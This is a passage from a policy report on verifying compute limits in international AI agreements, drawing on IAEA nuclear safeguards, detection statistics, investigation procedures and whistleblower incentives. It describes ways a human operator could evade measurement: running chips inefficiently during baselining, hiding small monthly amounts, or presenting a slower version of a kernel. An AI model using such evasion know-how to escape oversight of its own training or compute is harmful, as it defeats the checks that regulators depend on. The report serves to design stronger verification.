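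A violation is the same amount of compute whatever the cluster's size, so larger clusters need tighter measurements. A β of 0.34 might be tolerable for 10,000 chips if inspectors have other ways to discover a secret project within three years. For 100,000 chips, the same β leaves them less than four months. The tolerance should apply to all of a prover's sites combined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training could let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, and twenty such groups have the same capacity as the 100,000-chip cluster.

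The rows without an fp16 restriction count int8 operations, which are not equivalent to operations in fp16 training. The executive order counted integer and floating-point operations alike, but $10^{26}$ integer operations would not produce the same model as $10^{26}$ floating-point operations. An int8 number has only 256 possible values, evenly spaced. Training makes many small corrections to a model's parameters, and rounding removes any correction much smaller than the gap between adjacent values. The bounds of 1.16 and 0.34 are also based on the energy used to multiply zeros, and multiplying zeros does not train a model. The bound of 0.059 is based on running a layer of a finished model, so 210 months is not an estimate of how long secret training would take.

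A verifier concerned only with fp16 training could use the fp16 rows. But a prover can still benefit from int8 operations, for example by running a trained model to generate training data for another model. An agreement therefore has to specify which operations count towards a violation.

### How nuclear inspectors set a detection goal

Nuclear inspectors also have to rule out a small diversion from a large flow that they can't measure perfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the harm it wants to prevent. Its safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts, from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. That time determines how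 quickly inspectors have to notice a loss.

An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of hidden computation and a detection time in the same way. If the quantity were $10^{26}$ operations, a cluster of 100,000 A100s that abandoned its declared work entirely could reach it in about 37 days at its fp16 peak, so a yearly check would come too late. Baker and colleagues expect the cost of most checks to rise roughly in proportion to their speed.

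The next step is to compare the goal with what inspectors can measure. They work out how much material a plant should contain, subtract what they find, and call the shortfall *material unaccounted for*. Measurement errors produce some shortfall even at an honest plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula for the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect:

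$$E = 3.29\,\sigma A$$

Here $\sigma$ is the relative measurement error and $A$ is the amount of material that passes through the plant between inventories. The 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations above zero has a 5% chance of going off when no material is missing. A real loss has to be 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

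Lyman cites a 1990 estimate for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, in which a 1% error made $E$ 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than 30 significant quantities. With monthly inventories and the same relative error, $E$ would be about 20 kilograms, and a diverter could still take less than that every month. Lyman is a critic of the nuclear industry, and instruments may have improved since 1990. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the error grows with the size of the plant while a weapon needs only about 8 kilograms.

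According to Lyman, the IAEA responded for a time by using a relaxed goal that reflected what its instruments could detect. The parties to an AI agreement could make the same mistake by adopting a tolerance of 0.34 because verifiers can achieve it. They should instead base the tolerance on the size of a violation. If the measurements are not good enough, the parties could limit cluster size or allow more physical inspections, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as a frequent substitute for missing technology.

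The IAEA also distinguishes an *abrupt* diversion from a *protracted* one, in which a state takes small amounts that eventually add up to a significant quantity. A running total helps detect protracted diversion. Suppose a verifier's monthly estimate of unexplained work has a random error with a standard deviation of 5% of monthly capacity, and the alarm is set at 15%. A prover that hides 5% every month has only a 24% chance of setting off an alarm within a year. Over twelve months, the hidden work adds up to 60% of one month's capacity, while the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, to about 17%. An alarm on the total set at three standard deviations, or 52%, would have a 68% chance of catching this prover.

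A running total can't do the same for the uncertainty behind β, which doesn't average out over time. In one test by Kimpson and colleagues, an honest run used 1,291 joules on average, with a standard deviation of only 4.4 joules, and they set the alarm three standard deviations above the average. A cheating run that hid 0.19 of the chip's capacity used 1,279 joules, which is below the honest average, so even a very precise alarm would not have detected it.

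### Safety factors and false alarms

To allow for a hardware advantage it can't rule out, a verifier can divide the legal threshold by a safety factor. If the limit is $10^{26}$ operations and the prover's chips might do three times as much as the verifier calculates, the verifier would act when its calculation reached $3.3\times10^{25}$. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a similar proposal for nuclear safeguards, in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, recommended cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The IAEA's glossary still gives 8 kilograms for plutonium. Thresholds may be hard to lower once an agreement is in force, so including the factor from the start would be safer.

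The right safety factor can be larger than the suspected hardware advantage. Chips with twice the assumed speed and half the assumed energy use multiply the basic power bound by 2.8. With re-execution at a known clock speed, halving the energy alone more than quadruples the bound. The verifier should therefore recalculate the bound with the better chip's figures. The bound of 1.16 already allows for declared work on low-energy data, so the safety factor should cover only what the bound leaves out, to avoid counting an uncertainty twice.

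A lower threshold burdens honest operators. A developer who declares a legal run of $5\times10^{25}$ operations would exceed the $3.3\times10^{25}$ at which the verifier acts. An operator with no large runs may also face more false alarms about unexplained work. The table uses the 5% random error from the earlier example and starts from an alarm at 15% of capacity. If $p$ is the chance of a false alarm in one month, the chance of at least one in a year is $1-(1-p)^{12}$.

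| Safety factor | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm in one month | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected false alarms per year at 100 honest clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.13% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 24% | 27 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.7% | 56% | 80 |
| 3 | 5% | 16% | 87% | 190 |

The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are independent from month to month. Some honest operators would set off false alarms far more often than this calculation suggests. The honest operator in the earlier utilisation example, with 27% of its chip-hours unexplained, would set off even the 15% alarm almost every month. The verifier could give this operator its own baseline, but a prover might then deliberately run its chips inefficiently while the verifier set the baseline.

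Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detecting a diversion, as the public has accepted stricter airport security. That argument is harder to apply to a data centre if an alarm can stop the work of thousands of chips than if it only leads to another measurement.

### What to do about an anomaly

An alarm is weak evidence when violations are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 clusters is cheating, and a test catches 95% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest clusters. Only about 16% of alarms would be real. If a second test of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance of a real violation would rise to about 78%, provided the tests' errors were independent. To make shared errors less likely, the second test should use a different meter and, if possible, a different method, such as counting chip-hours instead of measuring energy.

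If the anomaly remains, the verifier would ask the operator to explain it. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of arms control, in which experts from both sides discuss ambiguous findings. The cause may be an accidental fault that the operator would want to know about. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, safeguards accounting gave the first sign of a leak containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, although Lyman notes that detection took about eight months.

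An unsatisfactory explanation would lead to a focused investigation, in which the verifier re-runs more of the declared work and opens a sample of chips. Nuclear inspectors choose samples large enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity with a required probability, as *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains. A verifier could do the same. A significant quantity of $10^{25}$ hidden operations a year would be about 10% of the example cluster's yearly fp16 capacity. If the prover relied on chips twice as fast as normal to perform those operations, the random sample of 29 chips calculated earlier would be enough.

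Baker and colleagues would allow more intrusive inspections if the doubt persists. A compliance test normally reveals only whether the operator passed, but it could be designed to reveal more, and inspectors could eventually read the operator's code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, which would stop any violation there but could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a prover can't build up a serious violation out of many doubtful ones.

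Each step needs a deadline. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, probably as residue inside the equipment. Lyman reports that the IAEA wanted to cut the equipment open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then took more than two years and $100 million to reduce the shortfall to less than 10 kilograms. With a delay that long, a 100,000-chip cluster could complete $10^{26}$ hidden operations even under the tightest bound in the table.

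The agreement should also settle what happens if the prover refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could treat refusal as a sign of a real violation, or define refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second rule would let the verifier act on an unexplained anomaly without having to prove that a secret model exists.

### When to recalibrate

All these decisions depend on measurements of particular chips and software, which can become outdated. The IAEA requires states to update a facility's design information before any planned modification that matters for safeguards, and after significant changes in how the facility operates. Operators of AI clusters could have a similar duty:

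| Change | What the verifier measures again |
|---|---|
| New chip model or manufacturing revision | Peak rates, energy per operation, overhead and a sample of the circuits |
| New number format | Its speed and energy use relative to the declared format |
| New kernels (the small programs that run on the chip) | Best achievable utilisation and lowest energy per useful operation |
| New firmware, power limits or cooling | Clock speed, voltage and overhead |

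If hidden work could run 8.75 times as fast as fp16, as it can in Rubin's 4-bit format, and every other figure stayed the same as for the A100, the basic power bound would rise from 1.16 to about 1.9. Rubin's real bound could be even higher, because shorter formats usually use less energy per operation.

Developers may change their kernels every week, so the verifier can't recalibrate after each change. The agreement could require a report only when a change improves speed or energy use by more than a set amount, such as 5%. Calibrations should expire on a fixed date, because a cheating prover won't report the changes that matter most. If the verifier keeps its original readings, it can recalculate its estimates for earlier months when someone discovers a faster method.

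### Disclosure and trade secrets

A duty to report efficiency advantages would conflict with an operator's commercial interests. A company that has found a way to train 20% faster has reason to hide it from competitors, and a government may regard the same information as a military secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and warns that even basic facts about computing capacity could reveal other sensitive information. It suggests tamper-detecting meters and neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

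For compute accounting, the verifier needs to know how large an efficiency advantage is, but not always how it works. The operator could run its secret kernel in a neutral data centre, where the parties would measure its speed and energy use and release only those figures. A rival would still learn from the figures that an improvement is possible and roughly how large it is. The figures could also understate the advantage, since the operator could bring a slower version of the kernel.

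An engineer who knows that a cluster reaches 55% utilisation could, without revealing any code, tell a verifier that a declaration of 40% is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees should regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, each for the same length of time, so that a longer visit doesn't identify a whistleblower. The parties would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and would exclude transfers of models, data and code.

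Financial rewards could give employees a stronger reason to speak up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information helps produce. Rewards might also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when the verifier can confirm the claim independently. They are unsure whether any incentive would overcome a determined effort to select loyal staff and limit what each of them knows. A secret kernel might need only a few people, while altered chips would probably involve designers and factory workers as well.

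The agreement could also reward operators that promptly report an advantage by paying them, giving them time to correct their accounts, and guaranteeing that the verifier will keep the method confidential. Concealing an advantage would be a violation even if nobody could show what the operator had done with the spare capacity. This would make the duty to report useful even against operators that cheat, because an engineer's testimony and a repeated benchmark may be enough to prove concealment, while proving a secret training run could require finding the model.
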